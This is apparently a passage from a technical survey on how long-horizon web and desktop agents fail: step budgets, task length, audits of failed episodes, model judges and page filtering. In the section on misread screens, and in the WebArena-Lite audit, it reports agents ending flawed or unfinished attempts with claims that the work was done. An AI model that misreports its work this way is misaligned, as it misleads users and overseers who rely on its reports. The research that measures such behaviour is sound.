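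Live episodes can also go worse than the simple model predicts. If an agent sets the wrong date and doesn't notice, every later page will show the wrong flights, which can't happen with Mind2Web's saved pages.

It is also unclear what $n$ should be, since agents take different routes. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), people averaged 7.9 steps on WebArena tasks, while two agents averaged 15.0 and 20.2. The agents' actions matched the human route on 82% and 58% of steps, respectively. Many of the other steps may have been reasonable alternatives, so these percentages can't serve as $p$ either.

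### Longer tasks are harder in other ways

A longer instruction usually contains more conditions, such as a price range, a date and a minimum rating. Each condition adds steps and a filter to set, and errors with filters and sorting made up most of Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web. If an agent fails more often on tasks with longer instructions, the cause could be either the extra steps or the filters.

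The difficulty levels in *Odysseys* have the same problem. Jang and colleagues call a task easy if its plan has at most five steps and it involves fewer than three websites, while hard tasks have longer plans and involve more sites. A single step, such as finding a recipe, can take many clicks. Most of the hard tasks also come from a separate process, in which the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to turn a short browsing task into one that could take hours. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. That drop combines the effects of length, the number of websites and how the tasks were written.

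Failure can also make an episode longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A chart of success against the number of steps the agent took would then show longer episodes failing more often, even if length did not cause failure.

Measuring length in human time doesn't solve the problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, studied agents' results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most of the tasks were in software and research engineering. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance on one day's work would have a 25% chance on two days' work.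 Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data.

In a footnote, Ord also described how a mixture of tasks could distort the curve. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every hour of length on one kind of task, and with every four hours on another. On an equal mix of the two, it completes 28% of 4-hour tasks. If the risk of failure were constant across the mix, it would complete 8% of 8-hour tasks (28% squared). It actually completes 13%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind. The risk therefore seems to decline as tasks go on, although it is constant within each kind of task.

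This matters because Ord dropped his hypothesis in 2026, after later analyses suggested that the risk does decline during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't support that conclusion. METR fits the success rate with

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the length at which half of attempts succeed, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. If $\beta$ is below 1, the same curve can come from tasks in which the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises. Running every task several times narrows the possibilities. But it still doesn't show whether the first ten minutes of a long task are as easy as a ten-minute task.

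### Changing only the length

To isolate the effect of length, researchers need the same kind of task at several lengths, with equally hard steps that require the same skills. The step budget has to grow with the task. Ideally, researchers would also compare the agent's accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions share.

Sinha and colleagues came close to testing length alone. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and only the number of turns changed.

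All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, however, the best model in the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of attempts would still have been correct. Accuracy on single turns fell as the exercise went on, so assuming a fixed error rate was too optimistic.

The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate a model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

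The exercise shows that length can cause failure by itself, at least in some models. It is weaker evidence about web agents, which have many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues found the same effect of past errors in more realistic tests, including WebShop, a simulated shopping site. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Zhao compared accuracy on shared steps in four experiments with two open reasoning models. When the task asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the first half, which was the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop, about half of it in the second model. Some of the apparent effect of doing more steps therefore comes from having a longer prompt to read.

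### HORIZON: adding steps to tasks that agents can do

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to vary length in realistic tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon $H^*$, the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted steps do not count. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has an intrinsic horizon of 8.

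The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. **Depth extension** inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. **Breadth extension** joins $s$ separate tasks into one, so that

$$H^*(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s)$$

where $H^*_i$ is the intrinsic horizon of task $i$ and $\varepsilon(s)$ is the number of extra actions needed to switch between tasks and keep track of them. They used depth extension for operating-system and database tasks, and breadth extension for WebArena tasks and for a simulated robot with two arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 made 3,132 attempts in total and succeeded in 36.3% of them.

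Success fell in all four areas, but at different lengths. On the web it collapsed after the researchers joined only a few tasks, while operating-system and database tasks held up longer. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% on longer ones. If each level added one more task of the same difficulty, the fixed-error model would predict 86%, 79% and 74%. But the robot's agent wrote its whole plan in advance, so it couldn't see a mistake and correct it.

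These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated tasks, but joining tasks changes more than their length. In one plan, the robot tried to pick up a second cube while still holding the first. In one web attempt, the agent added a laundry detergent to a wish list, looked up the total of a cancelled order as instructed, and then went back to add a detergent again. Neither mistake could have happened in a single task, because both are failures to keep track of several goals. Longer tasks often require this, but a task can be long without having several goals.

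The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the drop. For the web and operating-system tests, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a first run. Some of those successes were probably lucky. If the true success rate on the chosen web tasks was 90%, the success rate on three joined together would be 73%, even if length had no extra effect.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory problems become the dominant failures as tasks get longer. They used a language model to sort failures into seven categories. But they report the results by area and by model, and don't compare short tasks with long ones.

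| Area or model | Planning errors | Memory limits | Other large categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 74.9% | 6.2% | Changes on the page that the agent missed or couldn't handle, 11.3% |
| Operating system | 36.7% | 15.1% | Misread instructions, 25.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, all areas | 64.9% | 18.3% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all areas | 46.5% | 2.2% | Changes in the environment, 32.5% |

Planning errors are common, but they may be just as common on short tasks. The researchers mark three categories as typical of long tasks: running out of memory, forgetting an earlier instruction and building on earlier mistakes. Together they account for at most 14% of failures on web tasks. The mix of failures also differs so much between the two models that a change of model could be mistaken for an effect of length.

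### Odysseys: twice as many steps

In their main experiment, Jang and colleagues limited each attempt at an *Odysseys* task to 100 steps. Running Claude Opus 4.6 for 100 steps took about half an hour and cost $2.50. The agent reached the limit on 39% of the 200 tasks. They then raised the limit to 200 steps.

| Step budget | Tasks fully completed by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
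| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

With the larger budget, the agent completed 64 more tasks, 58% of the 111 it had failed within 100 steps. The model and the tasks were the same, so the agent was able to do most of the tasks it had failed but needed a larger budget to finish them.

The step limit also caused much of the steep drop in success from medium to hard tasks. With 100 steps, the agent had left only 14 easy and medium tasks unfinished, so at least 50 of the successes gained with extra steps must have been on hard tasks. That raised its success rate on hard tasks from 11.0% to at least 57%.

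The agent didn't become noticeably less productive in longer episodes either. Jang and colleagues divide each task's score, including partial credit, by the number of steps. The average was 1.06% per step with the smaller budget and 1.08% with the larger one.

Extra steps did not help Qwen-3.5-9B, a weaker model. On a set of 76 hard tasks, it completed one task within 100 steps and no more by 200, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 10% to 64.5%. Qwen often switched back and forth between tabs without making progress. Only 10.5% of its attempts reached the 200-step limit, so running out of steps can't explain most of its failures.

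### When more steps would help

An agent that stops before the step limit can't have failed because it ran out of steps. GPT-5.4 scored zero on seven *Odysseys* tasks. On four of them it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then ended the episode after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser.

Reaching the limit doesn't prove that the budget was too small, though. In one HORIZON attempt, the agent had the cancelled order's total on the screen at step 32, but kept opening the shop's video games section until it ran out of steps at 60. With 200 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 still hit the limit on 14.5% of *Odysseys* tasks. In one of these tasks, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for a birthday weekend and never wrote the summary the user had asked for. A larger budget might have been enough, but a person would have stopped comparing prices much sooner. Jang and colleagues calculate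 that the agent would have completed only 86% of the tasks even if every attempt that hit the limit had eventually succeeded.

A better test is to raise the limit on tool calls. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, reports the success rate and the share of attempts that ran out of calls. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 improved success and sharply reduced the number of attempts that ran out. Raising it from 10 to 15 changed little, so the remaining failures mostly had other causes.

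By this standard, 30 steps are enough for most WebArena tasks. *Hippo* (2026), which tests a way for agents to learn from past attempts, reports averages of 8.1 to 13.4 steps, depending on the website. Between 2.8% and 10.3% of attempts reached the limit, so raising it could have added at most 10.3 points to the success rate on any one site. Tighter limits do matter. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), every agent improved on WebArena when its limit rose from 10 steps to 15 or from 15 to 20, though the ranking stayed almost the same. In *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents working with 3D scenes, the ranking did change as the limit rose from 10 steps to 150.

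Equal step budgets also don't allow every agent the same number of actions. On *Odysseys*, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per step and issued as many as 24 in one step, while Claude Opus 4.6 always issued one. At those rates, a limit of 100 steps allows about 200 actions for GPT-5.4 and 100 for Claude Opus 4.6.

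## How the cause of a failed episode is identified

A score of zero doesn't show whether an agent ran out of steps or failed for another reason. The table lists seven causes that could each produce a zero on the shampoo question described earlier, whose correct answer is January 3, 2023. The details are invented.

| Cause | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | The agent answers "3 January 2023", but the program accepts only "January 3, 2023" |
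| Broken task | The reference answer gives the date of an older order |
| Step budget | The agent opens the orders one by one, starting with the oldest, and reaches the limit before it finds the right one |
| Perception | The agent opens the right order but reads the date as January 8 |
| Navigation | The agent searches the shop's catalogue and never opens the list of orders |
| Reasoning on the right page | The agent sees an order date and a delivery date, and answers with the delivery date |
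| Stopping too early | The agent opens the newest order, finds no shampoo and answers "N/A" |

Each cause needs a different fix. Reading screenshots better wouldn't help an agent that never opens the list of orders, and no change to the agent can correct a wrong reference answer. A fault in the harness, such as a rejected click command, can look like a failure of perception or navigation.

### The first consequential error

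Agents often make several mistakes in one episode, so reviewers need a rule for choosing the one that mattered. Gan and colleagues look for the first consequential error, which is the earliest action, omission or mistaken belief that clearly lowered the agent's chance of finishing the task in its remaining steps. They don't count harmless exploration.

One way to write this definition is to let $V_t$ be the agent's chance of success if it carries on from the situation after step $t$. The first consequential error is then at step

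$$t^* = \min\{\,t : V_{t-1} - V_t \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest drop that the reviewer considers important.

In the nine-action flight search described earlier, the agent might click the airport in Springfield, Missouri, at the second action when the user wanted Springfield, Illinois. It might then enter the right destination and date, open the list of flights, compare the fares and accurately report what the page shows. The visible error would be the wrong fares in the final answer, even though the agent did the last seven actions correctly. A developer who looked only at the end might try to improve how the agent reads fare tables, which already works.

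*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes a similar case from a real run. At step 3, the agent clicked a link to "The Chair (2007 film)" when it needed a TV show. The paper's analysis program found this step by comparing the failed run with successful ones. If an agent gets stuck in a loop, the program marks the step where the loop begins and ignores the repetitions.

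Longer episodes make the cause harder to find. A reviewer can easily reread nine actions. In a 200-step episode, the agent may choose the wrong airport 150 steps before the first sign of trouble and make other mistakes in between, some of which it repairs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that model judges can also be unreliable on such long records. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tested six automatic methods on 1,140 failed runs in which people had marked the cause. All six did worse on these runs than on an older set of 184, but the two sets also differ in subject and type of work, so length may not be the reason.

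Researchers also define the cause differently. *LongRCA Bench* counts an error only if the agent hasn't repaired it by the end. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asks a model to find the error without which the run could have succeeded. If the agent chose the wrong airport and later the wrong date, correcting only one would still leave the wrong fares, so neither error strictly meets that definition. Under Gan and colleagues' rule, the choice of airport is the cause.

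Repeated actions can also lead two careful reviewers to name different steps as the cause of the same failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) treats a first unsuccessful search as reasonable exploration and marks every repetition as an error. If an agent runs the same useless search ten times, this rule marks nine steps, while a rule that marks only the start of the loop marks one.

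Researchers could estimate $V_t$ on a website they can reset by restarting the agent several times from each step and counting the successes. But ten restarts from each step of a 30-step episode would take 300 extra runs, so the two audits described next relied on reviewers' judgement.

### Checking whether the agent failed at all

Dong and colleagues first asked whether each of their 150 recorded failures was real. They sorted the attempts into four groups:

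| Benchmark | Attempts checked | Real failures | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three other web benchmarks | 70 | 57 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Together, the rejected work and the broken tasks account for 23 wrong verdicts out of 150 (15.3%). The share was 21.7% for WebArena and 17.5% for OSWorld. These samples are too small to show which benchmark is less reliable, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 10% to 42% for WebArena and about 10% to 29% for OSWorld.

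In one WebArena case, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum and still failed. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery. The OSWorld attempts used the repaired version of the benchmark, so the repairs had not removed every fault.

Dong and colleagues then looked for the earliest decisive error in the 122 real failures. In 48 of them (39.3%), the agent didn't check its work properly or didn't notice what its actions had done. In 43 (35.2%), it made a planning error, such as ignoring part of the instruction. In only 17 (13.9%), it had a sensible plan but failed to carry it out, and nine of those errors were clicks or other actions aimed at the wrong place. The remaining 14 were ambiguous or fitted none of these groups. In OSWorld's first tests in 2024, more than 75% of the failures examined contained inaccurate clicks.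 That figure is higher partly because it includes episodes where a bad click didn't cause the failure.

The most common single problem, found in 36 failures, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one episode, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Dong and colleagues call this a feedback error if the agent had a workable plan and didn't notice that its click did nothing, and a planning error if it couldn't find an alternative. The screenshots could look identical in both cases, so the reviewer also has to rely on the agent's written reasoning.

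### A human review of WebArena-Lite

Gan and colleagues audited GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite in four set-ups. In each, a model compared the result of every action with what the agent had intended and updated a running summary of progress. For most tasks, two of the set-ups also gave the agent a written guide to useful pages, required fields and things to check, but not the answer. Two further set-ups used a small Qwen model, without human correction.

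| GPT-5.5 set-up | Step budget | Official successes | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Summary and guide | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Summary only | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Summary and guide | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The reviewers changed a verdict from failure to success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted equivalent wording, harmless extra text, and a different order if the user hadn't asked for a specific one. They didn't accept half-finished forms, answers with no support on the page, or claims that appeared only in the agent's own summary. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped before running it. The reviewers kept the verdict of failure, although the agent reported substantial progress in its summary.

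Because the reviewers checked only failures, their corrections could only raise the scores.

In the best set-up, 102 runs were real failures. Gan and colleagues assigned each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without finding anything new | 32 |
| Running out of steps before reaching the necessary page or state | 13 |
| Answering too early | 13 |
| Invalid commands | 9 |
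| Incomplete forms or edits | 8 |
| Choosing the wrong item or value | 6 |
| Other causes | 21 |

Repetition, whether of scrolling, identical actions, searches or moves between pages, accounts for 44 of these 102 failures. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, repeated plans and actions account for 56 of 122. The two audits used different tasks and agents, yet repetition made up more than 40% of the real failures in both. This is useful for developers, since software can detect a repeated action with little computation. Repetition is less helpful for explaining why the agent got stuck. An agent may scroll up and down because it overlooked a line of text, or because it opened the wrong page five steps earlier.

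The published totals show what kind of error came first, but not at which step. 40 failures in which the agent used up all its steps give a rough indication. In these attempts, the agent had at some point met an average of 56.2% of the task's requirements. It had met at least 80% in eight attempts and all of them in none. Many attempts therefore made progress before the agent got stuck, though an early mistake could still have made the last requirements impossible to meet.

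Each set-up ran only once per task, which limits what any single diagnosis can show. With 25 steps, 20 tasks succeeded only with the guide and 14 only without it. This net gain of six tasks could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.39$). Some of these 34 tasks might have changed outcome if the researchers had run the same set-up again.

### Websites that record what each click achieved

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this guesswork in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* by having the websites keep the record. Their WEBSTEP benchmark has 1,800 tasks on ten websites they host themselves. A program behind each site stores a semantic state with two parts. One part describes where the agent is, including the open page, search terms and filters. The other lists what the agent has seen about each item, such as its price or seller.

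Every click goes to this program, which updates the state and redraws the page. Clicking a box, typing a word and pressing Enter therefore appear in the record as one search, so no person or model has to work out afterwards what the agent did.

In one task, the agent has to find a message from Finley Clark and react to it with a fire emoji. Fara, a small web agent, failed because it never found the message. Another agent, GUI-Owl, found the message but failed because it added the wrong emoji.

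Chung and colleagues measure the two abilities separately. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its final action was the right one. Execution is the share of those cases in which the agent then completed the task. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the overall success rate. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives an estimate of how many of each agent's failures happened because it hadn't settled on the right item.

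| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Failures before the right item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 86% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 82% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 79% |
| OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 61% |

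All six agents failed mostly at finding the right item, but a larger share of the two strongest agents' failures came after they had found it. Every agent had the same tasks and definitions, so this difference comes from the agents.

The records can also show where a failed run went wrong. Chung and colleagues take a failed and a successful run of the same task, find the last state both reached, and compare what each agent did next. When neither agent finished the task at that point, the failing one had most often opened the wrong item (33 to 79% of cases, depending on the agent). When an agent finished too early, it had usually skipped looking at an item's details or visiting another page. This method can identify the wrong step, though, because an agent may leave the successful route for another good one and make its real mistake later.

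WEBSTEP's precision depends on its artificial websites. They have none of the slow loading or changing content of live sites, and researchers couldn't add the same records to an existing website without rebuilding it.

### OSWorld-Pro: desktop tasks divided into subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides desktop tasks into subgoals. Its 305 tasks have 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. OSWorld-Pro examines every step, whereas the checkpoints in *OSWORLD 2.0* describe only the final state. Annotators marked which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. They produced 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours of work.

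A task counts as a success if the agent completes every subgoal that people considered possible. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The gap was much larger for MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which scored 28.9% on these tasks and 75.2% on OSWorld.

The tasks involve an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux, so these gaps don't show that OSWorld's scoring is too generous. MiniMax M3 succeeded on 40.2% of the tasks that tested less common applications, but only 10.1% of those that tested unfamiliar systems.

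The step labels help explain MiniMax M3's low score. Only 39.0% of its clicks moved a subgoal forward, compared with 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, and it often missed basic targets such as the button that closes a window. It also spent an average of 64 steps on each possible subgoal it failed to complete.

Models with nearly equal scores can also differ in partial progress. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the possible subgoals and 74.8% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the subgoals but 75.7% of the tasks. If every task had the same number of subgoals, GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed about 27% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Claude Opus 5 about 59%. Since each subgoal depends on earlier ones, a single early failure could account for many of the missing subgoals.

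### How well model judges agree with people

Paying people to review every step of every run is too expensive, so a model usually does it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which receives a whole episode at once, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. Its judgment of whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human label 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

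The judge was much worse at deciding whether a subgoal was possible. On a measure that weights possible and impossible cases equally, it scored 61.9, compared with 91.6 for a second person. It called 5.1% of cases impossible, while people called 15.3% impossible. For progress, the judge scored 74.7 and the second person 94.1. These questions are harder because a missing menu option might be in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened yet. The official scores use human labels for what is possible, so the judge's errors on that question don't affect them.

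Even with 94.1% agreement on single subgoals, many tasks could contain a wrong verdict. If the errors were independent, about 42% of tasks with nine subgoals would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in confusing episodes, so the true share is likely lower.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. Dong and colleagues compared judges using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

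where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts about whether a failure was real. But most failures were real, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, and their kappa was 0.71. On the cause of the failure, it was only 0.41.

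Two groups of people checked 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models had disagreed. The groups agreed with each other on 85.6% of the verdicts ($\kappa = 0.59$), and each group agreed with each model on 76.0 to 81.7% ($\kappa$ between 0.19 and 0.32). Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample. Still, Claude considered 7.7% of the official verdicts on these 104 attempts wrong, while one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong, so the estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge.

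Judges also need the screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of cases of rejected correct work they found fell from 14 to eight for GPT-5.5 and from ten to six for Claude.

### Did the agent fail to find the page, or fail once it was there?

Two analyses seem to contradict each other on this question. *WebNavigator* (2026) presents an agent that explores each website in advance and builds a map of its pages. When the agent describes the page it needs, the software picks the best match and takes the agent there. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 63.3% of WebArena tasks. In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated questions that require information from at least two pages, either on one website or on several. They tested two agents without such a map, Browser Use and AgentOccam, both on GPT-4o.

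| | *WebNavigator* | *GTA* |
|---|---|---|
| Failures examined | All, in several parts of WebArena | Random sample of 100 |
| Labels per failure | One | Several allowed |
| Missed a required page | 12.4% | 90% |
| Failed on the right page | 58.7% | |
| Stopped too early | Counted as failing on the right page | 40% |
| Relied too much on the site's search box | | 40% |
| Reached the step limit | 9.1% | |
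| Faulty task or environment | 19.8% | |

The contrast is partly due to the labels. A typical *GTA* question asks for the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair has the higher rating. An agent that opens one product page and then answers has both stopped too early and missed a required page. If stopping early had been a separate cause and each failure had been given only one label, the 90% would have fallen to between 50% and 60%. In *WebNavigator*, a missed page counts only if the software picks the wrong page or none. An agent that never asks for the second page could therefore be counted as having failed on the right page.

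Some of the *GTA* failures may also come from bad tasks, and the error analysis doesn't count those failures separately. When people checked 100 of the generated answers, they agreed with 87. If the other 13 are wrong and an agent fails 80 of every 100 tasks, up to 16% of its failures could be on tasks with a wrong reference answer.

Even after these adjustments, the *GTA* agents missed pages much more often, and their design is the best-supported explanation. *WebNavigator* also compares its agent with AgentOccam on the WebArena tasks that involve several websites. Both agents used GPT-4o, and AgentOccam completed 25.0% of the tasks while WebNavigator completed 50.0%. Because the model and tasks were the same, at least some of AgentOccam's failures probably came from not finding the right page. The two agents also differ in the actions they can take, which may account for some of the gain.

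There is less evidence that length explains the contrast. *GTA* describes its tasks as long, but many need information from only two pages. WebNavigator's tasks on several websites took more steps than its average task (10.75 compared with 8.98), but the software didn't pick the wrong page in any of the failures on them. Length may matter more for agents without a map. On WEBSTEP, agents were generally worse at finding the right item when the shortest route was longer, though the two strongest agents kept up their performance for longer than the others.

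### Misread screens and unfinished work reported as done

The best agents of late 2026 make so few mistakes on short office tasks that researchers can trace the remaining ones in detail. In the Artificial Analysis office-task study described earlier, the agents saw only screenshots. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. For each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points.

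For the leading models, most of these losses came from two of the 52 tasks, both of which required following a drawn line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50, so its losses are not evidence that it often misreads ordinary spreadsheets.

Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks without a browser and let the models handle the files with code. The top models scored two to three points higher, roughly what they had been losing. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's label because it shows what happens when the suspected cause is removed. But using code also changes how a model edits a file, so the whole gain may not come from avoiding the need to read the screen.

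Running a task again often doesn't help. For four of the models, 29 to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. The agents' own reports are also unreliable. Agents were told to finish once they believed the work was complete, yet most of the flawed attempts ended with a report that it was done. Gan and colleagues found this less often on WebArena-Lite, where the agent claimed full completion in its summary of seven of the 102 failed runs.

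## Redundant page content and the cause of errors

An agent may overlook the right line because the page is crowded with other content. The record of an episode rarely shows whether this was the cause, since it contains the same crowded page either way. Redundant content can be **irrelevant content**, which the task doesn't need, such as the footer links on an order page, or **repeated content**, which the agent has already read, such as the list of orders after it clicks back.

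### Measuring the two kinds

Let $E_t$ be the set of elements in the observation at step $t$, and $N_t$ the ones the agent needs at that step. Let $L_t$ be the number of tokens in the observation, and $R_t$ the number that the agent has already read in the episode. Then

$$\text{irrelevant share} = 1-\frac{\sum_t |N_t|}{\sum_t |E_t|}, \qquad \text{repeated share} = \frac{\sum_t R_t}{\sum_t L_t}$$

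The table applies both measures to three observations from the shampoo search, using invented numbers. Every element has ten tokens, and every page has the same 40 menu and footer elements, which the agent first read on the home page.

| Observation | Elements | Needed | Already read | Irrelevant share | Repeated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of orders | 100 | 5 | 40 | 95% | 40% |
| Order with a lamp and toothpaste | 60 | 3 | 40 | 95% | 67% |
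| List of orders again | 100 | 5 | 100 | 95% | 100% |
| All three | 260 | 13 | 180 | 95% | 69% |

When the agent returns to the list, everything on it is repeated from the earlier visit, but the agent still needs the link to the next order. A harness that removed all repeated content would also remove that link.

A program can calculate how much of the page content is repeated, but how much is irrelevant is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the agent needs, and that depends on its route. For example, an agent that searches the shop needs the search box, but one that goes through "My Orders" doesn't.

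In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) note that an action such as opening a menu often leaves most of the page unchanged. Their software matches the elements of two consecutive observations and lists those updated, deleted or added. Because it compares only consecutive observations, it would treat the list of orders as new when the agent clicks back to it.

In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the current page and up to nine earlier observations, either in full or as a list of changes from one observation to the next. The earlier observations added about 32,300 tokens to the input in full and about 6,950 as changes, or 78% less. Probably around three quarters of the history was therefore repeated content, but this estimate is rough because the agent may have visited different pages in the two sets of runs.

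### Mind2Web's filter and the model that chooses

The filter in MindAct, Mind2Web's original system, works in two stages. First, simple rules delete invisible elements and ones that carry little meaning. This cuts the average page from 1,135 elements to 580. Deng and colleagues found that it kept the target element 94.7% of the time on the training data. Then a small language model scores the remaining elements against the instruction and the previous actions, and passes on the top 50.

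On new tasks, the 50 candidates included the target 88.9% of the time. Flan-T5 XL, the best of the larger models that choose among them, picked the right element on 55.1% of steps. It can't pick an element it never receives, so

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{available}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{available})$$

and its accuracy when the target was available was about $0.551/0.889 = 62\%$. The same calculation for all three tests divides the errors between the filter and the model that chooses.

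| Test | Target available | Right element | Right when available | Errors from the filter | Errors from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 88.9% | 55.1% | 62.0% | 11.1% | 33.8% |
| New website | 85.3% | 42.0% | 49.2% | 14.7% | 43.3% |
| New domain | 85.7% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 14.3% | 43.6% |

The last two columns are shares of all steps. In each test, the filter accounts for about a quarter of the errors. Accuracy is lower on new websites mostly because the models choose wrongly more often when the target is available. If the larger model had still been right 62% of the time in those cases, its overall accuracy would have fallen by about two points instead of thirteen.

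Repairing the filter would also raise the score by less than the filter's share of the errors suggests. If the candidates always included the target, a model that chooses correctly 62% of the time would gain about seven points. A model that always chose correctly from the existing candidates would score 88.9%.

The share of errors caused by the filter depends on which model it works with. GPT-3.5 had the same candidates on new tasks and picked the right element only 20.3% of the time, so the filter accounts for 14% of its errors. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 too often rejected every candidate, which a better filter wouldn't have prevented.

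These divisions are approximate for two reasons. The first is that Deng and colleagues average element accuracy within each task before averaging across tasks, whereas the availability figures may be plain averages over steps. Suppose one task has two steps, and the model gets both right. Another has eight steps, with the target available on six and chosen on three. Accuracy averaged by task is 69%, and the target is available on 80% of steps, so dividing the two gives 86%. But the model chose correctly on only five of the eight steps where the target was available, or 62.5%. The error is large here because the model did much better on the short task.

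The other uncertainty is whether the 88.9% includes targets lost in the first stage. If it doesn't, and the cleaning rules work as well on the test pages as on the training pages, the target was available on only about 84% of steps. In that case, the larger model was right on about 65% of the steps where the target was available, and the two filtering stages account for 35% of the errors.

The calculation also doesn't show that clutter caused the wrong choices. The larger model is given five candidates at a time, with the page content around them, and the ones it picks are regrouped in fives until one is left. If it starts with 50 candidates and picks one from every group, it has to pick the target in three successive rounds. An accuracy of about 85% per round would be enough to produce the 62%.

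### Where SeeAct loses the right element

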